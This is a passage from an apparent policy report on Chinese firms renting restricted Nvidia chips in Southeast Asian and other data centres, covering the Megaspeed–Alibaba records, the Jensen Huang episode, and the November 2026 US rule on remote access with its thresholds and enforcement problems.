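|---|---|---|---|
| 249 GB300 modules | $804 million | $3.2 million | 17,900 |
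| 2,362 H100 servers | $578 million | $245,000 | 18,900 |
| 2,248 H200 servers | $547 million | $243,000 | 18,000 |
| 1,088 H100 servers | $265 million | $244,000 | 8,700 |
| 818 H200 servers | $199 million | $243,000 | 6,500 |

The chip counts are based on an assumed eight chips per server and 72 per GB300 module. The GB300 is part of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. At $3.2 million, a module is almost certainly a complete rack, which Nvidia sells with 72 chips. If Speedmatrix received everything and none of the entries overlap, it bought about 70,000 chips.

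The operator also needs data-centre space for the chips. In May 2025 Megaspeed recorded an agreement with YTL DC South, a Malaysian data-centre owner, for 96 megawatts of capacity over seven years. The agreement was worth $897 million and required a $300 million bank guarantee. If each chip needs two kilowatts, including power for the servers, network and cooling, 96 megawatts would run about 48,000 of Nvidia's B200s. Megaspeed also recorded smaller Malaysian leases worth $122 million with Bridge Data Centres, $66 million with GDS and $53 million with Brightray Science.

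Much of the money apparently came from the customer. The Straits Times describes two March 2025 entries for Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by the Chinese technology group Alibaba, as refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 computing modules and $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. That is about $3.4 million per system, close to what Speedmatrix agreed to pay for each GB300 module four months later, so deposits of this size would in effect finance the purchase. However, AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) calls the $1.52 billion an order rather than a deposit, so it is uncertain how much cash Apex put up.

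In return, Speedmatrix pledged specified computer and network equipment, intellectual property and related rights to Apex as security for its obligations, under an agreement of 18 June 2024. Cheong and Liang (2026) report in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* that the pledge was still active on 11 November 2026. The Financial Times reported a broader pledge covering Speedmatrix's entire business, which had assets of 8.8 billion ringgit (about $2.2 billion) at the end of 2024.

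The pledge makes Apex look more like an owner than an ordinary cloud customer does. But although Apex could use the chips freely, it could not easily have seized the servers if Speedmatrix had defaulted. Apex is headquartered in China, so it would have needed a US licence to receive the restricted chips.

Contracts vary in length. Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years. Apex's main agreement with Megaspeed runs only to March 2028, although Megaspeed's lease with YTL lasts seven years. Megaspeed also recorded monthly service agreements with Apex in late 2024, worth about $14 million to $16 million each.

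### How data and models travel

To train a model, the developer sends its programs and training data to the rented servers, runs the job remotely and copies back the finished weights. Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the Chinese data-centre company GDS, told Asia Times that US rules restrict shipments of chips but not the movement of data or trained models. He is well informed about the business but has a commercial interest in it, since he also sits on the board of DayOne, which was spun out of GDS and runs data centres in Singapore, Malaysia and elsewhere.

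The training data can be much harder to move than the model. Over a connection of one gigabit a second, a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes, a plausible size for a large video collection) takes about three months to send. A model with a trillion weights, stored at eight bits each, takes a little over two hours.

Some developers have carried data abroad by hand. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data. They rented about 300 Nvidia servers at a Malaysian data centre, or about 2,400 chips if each server held eight. According to Asia Times, the Journal found that the trip did not appear to break any law. The drives held data rather than chips or American software, so the usual chip controls did not apply.

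### Why both sides want the arrangement

Offshore rentals appeal to Chinese developers mainly because they give lawful access to chips that the developers cannot lawfully buy. Renting abroad can also be much cheaper than finding the same chips in China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes financing documents for a rental of 32 servers in the Chinese city of Qingyang at 432 million yuan ($64.8 million). Bloomberg, which obtained the documents, estimated that this was about four and a half times the going rate in the United States. The documents name the AI company Moonshot as the customer. Moonshot disputes them, but the premium would be unsurprising for chips that US law bars from China without a licence.

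Chinese policy also pushes companies that prefer Nvidia's chips to look abroad, because Beijing wants data centres inside China to give priority to domestic chips. Tan thinks these companies mostly avoid American data centres, where renting was also legal, because Washington can more easily collect intelligence there. Hong Kong is a poor alternative because the chip controls treat it as part of China. It has also declined as a data hub since American companies began rerouting undersea cables to places such as Singapore and Taiwan.

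The operator gets a customer who commits before the servers arrive. AI hardware loses value quickly, and a company that has signed a seven-year lease owes the rent whether or not anyone uses its chips. Large deposits and long reservations pass some of that risk to the customer. A person familiar with the Alibaba deal told Reuters that such prepayments are common between data-centre firms and their customers, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026). Prepayment alone is not a sign that the parties are hiding something.

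### INF Tech, Tencent and ByteDance

INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI systems for finance and science. Tan takes this from a Wall Street Journal report of November 2025 and gives no price. INF Tech had enough computing power to train a serious model from scratch, though not to match the largest American training runs. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, which are slower than Blackwell chips. Tan considers 2,300 chips enough to adapt a leading model, but he overstates the shortfall when he calls them orders of magnitude too few to train a new one.

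Tencent's deal was more than six times as large. It agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, or $80,000 per chip. If Tencent used the chips continuously, it would pay about $3 per chip per hour under a three-year contract, or about $1.80 under a five-year one. Tan does not give the length of the contract or the location of the chips, which could be outside Japan even though the provider is Japanese.

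Less is known about ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that ByteDance and Alibaba were training AI models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Tan goes further, writing that both seem to have relied primarily on such chips for their most advanced models. Neither he nor Asia Times, which also cites the Financial Times, names the companies ByteDance rents from or says how many chips it rents or at what price.

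According to Tan, at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have also sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries. They may not have obtained it, but their interest makes it harder to treat offshore rental as purely commercial.

### Alibaba and Megaspeed

The Megaspeed records contain several further agreements with Alibaba's subsidiary Apex. One covers 2,248 computing modules for $445 million, and another covers 625 systems in Indonesia for about $340 million. A supplementary agreement worth $1.1 billion adds 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity, with delivery due by 28 February 2026. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second.

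Two of these figures match Speedmatrix's hardware orders, so it was probably buying particular machines to fill particular Alibaba orders. Speedmatrix ordered 2,248 H200 servers, the same as the number of modules in the $445 million agreement. In July 2025 it ordered 249 GB300 modules. The 44,820 petaflops come to exactly 180 per module, the dense 16-bit speed of one 72-chip rack. Tencent's 15,000 B200s would provide about 33,750 dense 16-bit petaflops, and INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips about 5,200.

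AsiaOne reports that the documents do not identify the end users of the computing power, establish whether Chinese firms used it remotely, or show hardware reaching China. Reuters could not establish whether anyone obtained any US licences the deals required. An offshore rental to Alibaba is still the most natural explanation of the records, and separate reports that Alibaba trained models in Southeast Asia support it.

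Culper Research, an American short-seller, suggested in May 2026 that Alibaba may have paid for Megaspeed's chips by sending billions of dollars through Apex. Cheong and Liang point out that Culper stood to gain if Nvidia's share price fell. The theory has since become more plausible, because corporate filings confirm the pledge and a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Apex had prepaid about $4.2 billion to Megaspeed and other companies. But that figure covers several companies, and financing another company's servers is different from smuggling them.

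### The investigations of Megaspeed

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International and changed its name in March 2023. It became an official Nvidia cloud partner that November. Alice Huang, its chief executive, controlled the company until late 2023, when she transferred her ownership to Swiftdata, which is also registered in Singapore. Megaspeed's ownership matters because of the headquarters test for chip purchases.

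In 2024 US authorities opened an investigation into possible export violations. Singapore opened its own in February 2025 into possible false declarations about server purchases. In June 2025 officials from the two countries inspected Megaspeed's premises in Singapore and interviewed Alice Huang, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. According to Megaspeed, she left that August.

Speedmatrix placed the order for 249 GB300 modules with Aivres in July 2025, a month after Nvidia had decided not to sell to Megaspeed. Nvidia would therefore not have been dealing with Megaspeed directly. It is unclear whether Aivres delivered the modules. According to AsiaOne, an Nvidia spokesperson has since said that the company is completing its checks on Aivres and does not plan to sell to it.

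On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries, Swiftdata and Apex on the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips to unauthorised users or uses, but did not find that any of them had smuggled chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Alibaba called Apex's listing "erroneous", said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and promised to challenge the decision. As of late November 2026, no authority had found that Megaspeed broke the rules, and Singapore was still investigating the company and six people linked to it.

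The listing quickly affected Megaspeed's business in Malaysia. CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that Malaysia advised its data-centre operators not to host, lease space to or serve seven listed companies, including Megaspeed. DayOne then ended its relationship with Speedmatrix, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). This threatens the computing power Apex reserved, and Apex's claim on Speedmatrix's servers is worth less if nobody will house them.

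### Jensen Huang's resignation and return

Megaspeed became widely known in November 2026 because of a scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive. On 8 November he publicly admitted to an extramarital affair. The New York Times reported that the affair was with Alice Huang, and that US authorities had identified her as an asset of Chinese intelligence. Reuters could not verify the intelligence allegation, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), and China has denied it. Singapore investigated Alice Huang over the server declarations, not for espionage.

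Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November (Reuters, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom*, 2026). Nvidia's board voted unanimously to reinstate him eleven days later, the same day Washington blacklisted Megaspeed. The board said it had received input from senior US officials and was confident his return posed no national security risk. President Trump said he had "convinced" the board (Nolan, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*, 2026).

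A committee of independent directors is still investigating reports that he was the target of a foreign intelligence effort. Nvidia has also created a board committee on national security and export controls and is looking for its first chief compliance officer. The Wall Street Journal reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission has opened a civil investigation into whether the company's disclosures misled investors.

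The relationship matters for export controls if it helped Megaspeed obtain chips or avoid scrutiny. Some reports have alleged that Alice Huang helped arrange smuggling deals, but Reuters could not verify the allegations. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, which suggests that any protection had limits by then but does not explain how the company had become such a large buyer.

The scandal also changed the rental market before any new rule appeared. By 12 November Chinese AI companies were trying to reserve Nvidia capacity abroad because they feared Washington would restrict remote access. AsiaOne reports, citing three unnamed people, that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed locking in capacity and that some companies had contacted data-centre operators. Washington did restrict remote access a week later, when the November 2026 rule took effect.

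### Moonshot and Kimi K3

In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the Beijing AI developer Moonshot of breaking US export controls. Moonshot had recently released its Kimi K3 model. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) quotes Kratsios as saying that the company had acquired servers with GB300 chips and "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models". He also accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model, a technique called distillation. Jensen Huang disagreed with the accusations, according to Stan's *White House* (2026).

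Moonshot needed a licence if it acquired the GB300s itself, even for delivery to Thailand, but renting time on them from a non-Chinese operator was still lawful in July. In the quoted statement, Kratsios did not give the number of chips, the price or the operator, so it is hard to tell how much of the alleged activity was illegal. He was also inferring what Moonshot had used the chips in Thailand for, since he said "likely".

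The Qingyang documents concern a different kind of deal, in which the servers are inside China. The contract dates from August 2026, after Kimi K3 appeared, so the chips in those servers could not have trained the original model. The servers contain Nvidia's B300 chips, another Blackwell product, and belong to Lingmeixin, a Beijing company whose website describes it as a drone distributor. Lingmeixin bought the servers from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks, and borrowed 200 million yuan ($30 million) from a Beijing bank against them and the Moonshot contract.

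Moonshot says it has no business relationship with the servers' owner and did not take part in or approve the financing. Moonshot's name disappeared from the records after Bloomberg asked for comment. The change could have corrected a false entry or removed a true one. How the chips reached China is also unknown, and Bloomberg could not confirm whether anyone had a US licence for them.

Moonshot has also reportedly tried to rent Nvidia chips in Europe from smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). This is not evidence that it found a supplier.

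### Which models developers trained on rented chips

The best-supported claim, reported by the Financial Times, is that Alibaba and ByteDance trained some of their leading language models on rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. In Alibaba's case, the Megaspeed records show agreements for enough hardware to do so. The $1.1 billion supplement alone would provide nearly eight times as many chips as INF Tech used. But the records do not show what anyone ran on the machines, and neither Tan nor Asia Times links a named model to a particular data centre. It would be a guess to say which versions of the companies' main models, Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao, were trained on rented chips.

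The public evidence on Kimi K3 comes mainly from Kratsios's statement. He may have had access to intelligence, but he was also arguing against a Chinese competitor whose model had just unsettled the American industry. INF Tech's rental is better documented, but its financial and scientific systems are much less prominent than Kimi, Qwen or Doubao.

Even a confirmed rental would not show that a developer did all its training abroad. A company can test ideas on chips in China, rent a foreign cluster for the largest training run, and then adapt the model back in China. A model described as "trained on rented Nvidia chips" could therefore have used them for anything from a single stage to most of its development.

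## The November 2026 rule on remote access

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department released a rule on renting advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, and it took effect three days later. Anyone supplying such chips to a data centre outside the United States needs a licence if the data centre will give Chinese-headquartered firms remote use of more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to five countries where US officials see a high risk of diversion, tightens the checks on chips that foundries make for outside designers, and repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

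The rule uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, where most people would say AI. In a footnote, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) attributes the term to Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. An "advanced SI semiconductor" is an AI chip already on the control list, such as the H100, and has no special connection with AI that outperforms humans.

### How the rule reaches rentals

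Some early coverage misdescribed the rule. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reported that BIS now treats remote access as an export, but a rental is still not an export. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) described limits on data centres in countries under a US arms embargo, but the rule depends on the location of the customer's headquarters, not the data centre.

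BIS instead controls the chip's end use, meaning what the recipient does with it. It already had end-use controls on missile work and on chemical and biological weapons. The new § 744.24 adds a control on supplying a large amount of computing power remotely to firms headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. Whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips, such as a server maker or the data centre's operator, must get a licence, but the Chinese customer does not need one.

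The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the rule narrows BIS's 2009 position without entirely overturning it. Congress may go further. The House has passed a bill from Representative Michael Lawler that would extend export controls to remote access itself, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

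The rule applies only when there is an export, reexport or transfer abroad, so it does not cover chips that stay in the United States, even though its text refers to data centres "wherever located". *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) pointed out in December that Chinese companies could still lawfully build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

The control covers nearly everything under 3A090, the main entry for AI chips, as well as computers containing those chips and related software and technology. It leaves out high-bandwidth memory sold on its own. The rule names no chipmaker (EconoTimes, *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide*, 2026), so it applies to AMD's advanced chips as well as Nvidia's. The H20 appears to fall outside the rule, because Nvidia designed it to stay below the 3A090 limits. If so, a data centre could rent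 a Chinese firm any number of H20s without a licence under § 744.24.

US rules often exempt a foreign-made product if American parts make up only a small share of its value. Morrison Foerster explain that this exemption does not apply here. An American chip remains covered after a foreign company builds it into a server, however little of the server's value it represents.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will review licence applications under the rule case by case, which can make renting a chip to a Chinese company easier to license than selling the company that chip. For direct sales to China, BIS (2026) offers case-by-case review only for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's B200 exceeds both limits. An application to sell it to a Beijing company therefore still faces a presumption of denial, while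 an application to supply it to a Japanese data centre that would rent it to that company would get case-by-case review.

### What a supplier has to know

A supplier needs a licence if, at the time of the transaction, it has "knowledge" that the chips are going to a data centre that will provide the controlled service. As elsewhere in BIS's regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and BIS can infer knowledge when someone deliberately avoids finding out.

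A server maker that sells 800 H100s to a Malaysian cloud operator does not have this knowledge just because some Malaysian operators have Chinese customers. That changes if the operator mentions that a subsidiary of a Chinese internet company has reserved all the servers and paid in advance. Prepayment is common and lawful, but here it shows the server maker who will use the chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers. A supplier that never asks who will use the chips would therefore struggle to claim ignorance.

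The rule covers "direct or indirect" access, and computing power provided "to or for" a covered company. An operator could not avoid the rule by renting to a Singaporean reseller that it knows will pass the capacity on to a developer in Beijing. The word "for" seems to cover a contractor outside China that trains a model on the Beijing developer's behalf, even if the developer's engineers never log in.

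### Which customers count

BIS applies the same headquarters test to remote access as to chip purchases, so the rule covers a Beijing company's Singapore subsidiary wherever it rents chips. A German carmaker's Shanghai subsidiary is probably covered too, because it is a separate company with its headquarters in China. If the carmaker had only a branch office in Shanghai, the rule would not apply, because the headquarters would be in Germany, even if the people using the chips worked in the same building.

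The required checks are broader than the ultimate-parent test. Suppliers must look for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the covered countries. If a Chinese investor owned 20% of a developer headquartered in Singapore, a supplier would have to investigate the stake, but the stake alone would not make the investor the developer's ultimate parent. The existing uncertainty over whether a jointly owned company can have two ultimate parents now affects rentals as well as purchases.

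### The threshold in chips

The control applies when the "aggregate TPP", the total for all the chips concerned, exceeds 12,000,000. The H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to pass the threshold.

| Hardware | TPP of one unit | Units needed to reach 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Server with eight B200s | 288,000 | 41.7 |
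| Rack with 72 Blackwell chips | 2,880,000 | 4.2 |

The rack figure is based on 180,000 trillion dense operations a second at 16 bits. Because TPP uses whichever number format gives the highest result, a rack that performs relatively better at 4 bits would have a higher score, and it would take fewer racks to reach the threshold.

The limit is low compared with the rentals that prompted the rule. INF Tech's 2,300 chips in Indonesia, if each matched a B200, would have a combined TPP of 82.8 million, about seven times the limit. Tencent's 15,000 B200s come to 540 million, or 45 times the limit. The 44,820 petaflops in the supplementary agreement between Megaspeed and Alibaba's subsidiary Apex come to about 717 million, or 60 times the limit. At an assumed two kilowatts per chip, 334 B200s would need about 0.7 megawatts, less than 1% of the capacity that Megaspeed leased from YTL.

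Small developers could still do a lot below the threshold. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, about 2.7 times the permitted capacity. A company with 757 H100s could do the same computation in about 2.7 times as long, assuming it used them equally efficiently. TPP measures how fast chips can work, not how much work they do. Although the rule refers to a significant "volume" of computing power, a firm that rents 757 H100s for a year stays below the limit, while one that rents 1,000 for a week exceeds it.

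It is also unclear whether chips rented by separate customers count together towards the threshold. In explaining the new control, BIS refers in one place to access for "an entity" headquartered in a covered country and elsewhere to access for "companies". If ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rented 100 H100s in the same building, each would be far below the threshold, but their combined total would exceed it by about a third, so a cautious operator would add them up.

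### Linked data centres

An operator could easily avoid a limit on single buildings by dividing its chips among several. The rule therefore also counts capacity across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

If an operator put 750 H100s in Malaysia and 750 in Indonesia, each site would have a TPP of about 11.9 million, just below the threshold. If a Chinese customer used both sites as one cluster to train one model, the sites would very likely count as linked, with a combined TPP of about 23.7 million. If the customer ran unrelated jobs at the two sites and nothing moved between them, the operator would have a good argument that they were separate. Intermediate cases, such as a training run that shares work between two sites without replicating data, are harder to classify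 because the definition joins its conditions with "and", which could mean that all of them have to be met.

The definition could matter most to large cloud companies, which ordinarily run many sites as one system. Five linked sites that each rented 200 H100s to Chinese firms would together exceed the threshold. Morrison Foerster suggests that such operators consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese-headquartered customers from the rest. It also suggests that companies comment to BIS on the threshold and the method for counting linked sites together.

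The linking test works less well when the suppliers are unconnected. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated operators without any one operator exceeding the threshold. The total of 3,500 chips would be more than four times the threshold. Training one large model on chips split this way would be awkward because they have to keep exchanging data, but the arrangement would suit five separate experiments or a service answering users' requests.

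### When the use changes later

A data centre that needed no licence when it bought its chips may need one later if its customers change. The rule treats the start of a service above the threshold as an in-country transfer, even if the chips do not move.

For example, a Japanese operator might buy 2,000 H100s for Japanese customers and then, six months later, agree to rent 1,000 of them to a developer in Shanghai. The original exporter did nothing wrong if it had no reason to expect this, but the operator needs a licence before it starts the new service. An operator that bought its servers second-hand has the same obligation, because the rule applies whether or not the party holding the chips took part in the original sale.

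Expanding service to an existing customer could have the same effect as taking on a new one. An operator already renting 700 H100s to a Chinese firm would exceed the threshold by adding 58 more, and would presumably need a licence for the whole service, not only the additional 58 chips.

### The exemption for recommender systems

The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the programs that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or posts to show people. BIS exempts them on the grounds that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption is valuable to companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, which train language models but also run very large shopping and video services.

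This creates a problem when one company does both kinds of work in the same building. A Chinese retailer might rent 2,000 H100s in a single data centre, using 1,500 to recommend products and 500 to train a language model. Together the chips have a TPP of 31.7 million, well above the threshold, but if only those training the language model count, the total is 7.9 million and the operator would need no licence.

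The second way of counting fits BIS's wording better, because the exemption is for a kind of system, not for a building or a customer. But it assumes that each chip has a fixed use. The retailer might use all 2,000 chips for recommendations during the day and for training a language model at night, when fewer people are shopping. It would then have far more than the permitted computing power for training, and the exemption should not cover the training. The operator might not notice, because the customer's engineers decide what to run.

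Recommenders and general language models also overlap. A retailer can use a language model to read product descriptions and predict what a shopper wants, and could use the same model in a chatbot. Training that model might count as work on either kind of system, depending on which use the retailer emphasised. An operator relying on the exemption would need contract terms that limit what the customer runs, and a way to check that the customer complies.

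### Five countries, foundries and the Diffusion Rule

Separately from the control on remote access, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. This requirement depends on the destination, so it applies even to one chip and when no Chinese company is involved. BIS chose the five countries because they present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". They include the countries where INF Tech and Megaspeed had their chips and where Moonshot allegedly used GB300s. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

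The rule excludes chips for companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in the United States, provided that the supplier reports the transactions. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. The exclusion applies only to the requirement for the five countries, so the control on remote access would still apply if the American company rented more than the threshold to a Chinese firm.

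The rule also warns that countries whose governments tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the US export control system, and that BIS could put the foreign companies involved on the Entity List. According to EconoTimes, Singapore's trade and digital ministries responded that they "do not condone" companies using ties to Singapore to get around other countries' laws, and that they were consulting affected businesses.

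The rule tightens a system that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced in January 2025, which requires foundries and chip packagers to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip. Designers without BIS approval or authorisation now have fewer ways to overcome that presumption if they or their ultimate parents are in places that face a licence requirement for AI chips. A small chip designer in Singapore could find it harder to get its products made in Taiwan even if it has no links to China. The change partly addresses Chris McGuire's complaint about foundries and Chinese shell companies.

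Repealing the AI Diffusion Rule also ends its control on model weights, which makes renting chips in the United States slightly more attractive to a Chinese developer that does not publish its weights. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, so the repeal does not remove chips made in Taiwan from US jurisdiction. BIS also restored earlier licence requirements for two other groups of countries.

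### Dates and existing services

BIS issued the rule as an "interim final rule", which took effect before the public could comment on it. According to Johnson, the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual notice. BIS can still change the text after reading the comments. The main dates are:

- 19 November 2026: The rule took effect.
- 21 December 2026: Qualifying shipments that were already on their way must arrive by this date to avoid the new requirements.
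- 19 January 2027: The 60-day comment period ends.
- 17 February 2027: Data centres that were already providing Chinese-headquartered firms with computing power above the threshold must have a licence to continue.

Some suppliers reacted immediately. According to Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the list, and Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not ship servers already on order.

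The February deadline is unusual because an existing rental may involve no new shipment or change of use, so there may be no transaction for BIS to license. An operator that continues renting without a licence after the deadline may "face future export restrictions", which suggests BIS's main threat is to cut off the supply of new chips. This could be more serious than a fine for an operator that needs to replace its servers every few years.

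Morrison Foerster also thinks the scope of this provision and its fit with the exemption for recommender systems need discussion. A data centre operator has 90 days to find out how much of its work for a Chinese social media company was for recommendations, which it may not know if it has served the company for years.

### The dispute over past rentals

The rule also contains several assertions about the legal status of data centres that gave Chinese-headquartered firms remote access before November 2026. If those data centres needed licences all along, the government could treat some old rentals as violations, even if the operator stopped all rentals to Chinese firms by February. Companies that knowingly repaired or bought the servers involved could also be at risk.

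BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" because Chinese-headquartered firms already needed a licence to receive the chips. The best argument for applying the older rules to rentals is that a customer who reserves a whole cluster for years is effectively its end user, which would make the rental an in-country transfer.

However, BIS wrote in 2009 that providing computing capacity was outside its rules. Wiley's lawyers conclude that, before November 2026, US controls did not bar data centres from offering remote access to places where exporting the chips would have required a licence. Lawler told Congress the same when he introduced his bill. In its summary of the rule, BIS refers to "new restrictions", which suggests that the old ones did not cover these rentals.

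The operators have the stronger case when they provide ordinary cloud services. Their case is weaker where a Chinese customer paid for particular machines, had exclusive use of them and held a legal claim over them, as Apex apparently did with some of Speedmatrix's equipment. That arrangement is quite different from the ordinary cloud service that BIS considered in 2009.

### Who wrote the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally writes its own rules, but its press release for this one, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes both the text and the order to write it to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

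The statement followed a public disagreement inside the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, was late in restricting exports of Nvidia chips to Megaspeed. ABC News reports that President Trump acknowledged the tension on the day the rule came out and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid damaging relations with China. Trump left that day for Asia, where he expected to meet China's leader, Xi Jinping.

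The Commerce Department may have done more of the work on the rule than the press release implies. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported, citing two people familiar with the process, that the department was completing such a rule, which could help it answer its critics. It is not publicly known how much of that draft reached the final version.

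The rule's authorship matters mainly for how BIS will apply it. BIS officials have to answer companies' questions, read the public comments and decide on licences under a rule that BIS says other parts of the government wrote. By early December 2026, BIS did not appear to have published guidance on how it would count customers, identify linked data centres or treat buildings with mixed uses.

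## Why restrictions on remote access are hard to enforce

A remote login leaves no customs record, so the evidence stays with the operator and the customer, who both want the rental to continue. Smuggled servers have to cross a border, where customs offices keep records that investigators can compare. According to Nanos and colleagues, China records server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times the server exports to China that Taiwan records. Much of the difference is probably servers that travelled through other countries, because China counts goods by country of manufacture and Taiwan by the country it ships them to. Many of them may be ordinary servers, but the gap gives investigators somewhere to start.

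To apply the November 2026 rule to a rental, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has to establish five facts:

| What BIS must establish | Main evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Who the customer is | Contracts, account details, payments | Operator, banks |
| Who owns the customer | Company registers, shareholder lists | Foreign governments, the customer |
| How much computing power it uses | Reservations, usage logs, bills | Operator |
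| What the computing power is for | Programs, training data, network traffic | Customer, and the operator in part |
| What the supplier knew | Emails, questionnaires, payment terms | Supplier |

Most of these records are outside the United States. To get them, BIS usually needs the operator's cooperation or help from the local government, though it can threaten to cut off an operator's future chips.

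### Who the customer is and who owns it

An operator knows which company signed the contract and who pays the bills, but it may not know who uses the chips, because the customer could be a reseller or a contractor. Tan notes that virtual private networks can hide where users connect from. Even an accurate location would prove little, because the rule depends on where the customer is headquartered.

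Ownership can be hard to trace even when nobody is breaking the law. The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips it cannot buy* reports that operators rarely named their Chinese clients while offshore rentals were still unrestricted. Alibaba dealt with Megaspeed through a Singapore shell company held by a Cayman Islands entity that Alibaba ultimately owned. Bloomberg learned this from documents that a server maker checking its customers might never see.

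A supplier's ownership can also change. Inspur, a Chinese server maker, went on the Entity List in March 2023. Asia Times reports that five months later, Inspur's publicly traded unit still described Aivres, the Californian server maker that supplied Megaspeed, as its wholly owned American distributor. The unit's next annual report did not mention Aivres. By November 2025 the Wall Street Journal was reporting that Inspur held only 33% of Aivres, below the 50% threshold BIS had set two months earlier for subsidiaries of firms on the Entity List. According to the New York Times, Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026.

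Aivres is a supplier, but an operator checking a customer would face the same difficulty. A check made when the customer signs a five-year contract can be out of date a year later, and a shareholder recorded as holding a minority stake may still control the company.

### How much computing power it uses, and for what

The operator has the best evidence of total use because it installs the chips and bills for them. A visiting inspector can count servers but cannot see who is using them, and many cloud customers can add or release machines within minutes. Electricity records show the size of a site but not each customer's share. To prove that Chinese-headquartered firms exceeded the threshold, BIS would need usage logs for the whole period.

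Those logs would still cover only one operator. Tan warns that a developer can spread a large training job over several clusters to hide its total computing use. No operator would see that total, and operators have no general duty to report usage to an agency that could add it up. Because the rule counts capacity in a single data centre or a linked group, some of this splitting may be lawful, in which case BIS would have no violation to act on even if it knew the total.

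The customer's purpose matters because the rule exempts recommender systems, and the clearest evidence of that purpose is the customer's own programs and data. Tan writes that cloud providers generally say they do not monitor customers' work, partly to protect privacy, though they have the technical means to do so. How much they can see depends on the kind of rental. If the customer rents whole servers and installs its own software, the operator may see little more than power use and network traffic.

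Network traffic still gives some clues about how a customer is using the chips. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips exchanging data in regular bursts for weeks, whereas the traffic from answering users' requests rises and falls with the time of day. But companies also train recommender systems, so a pattern typical of training does not show whether the customer is building a chatbot or a system that recommends products to shoppers.

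### What the supplier knew

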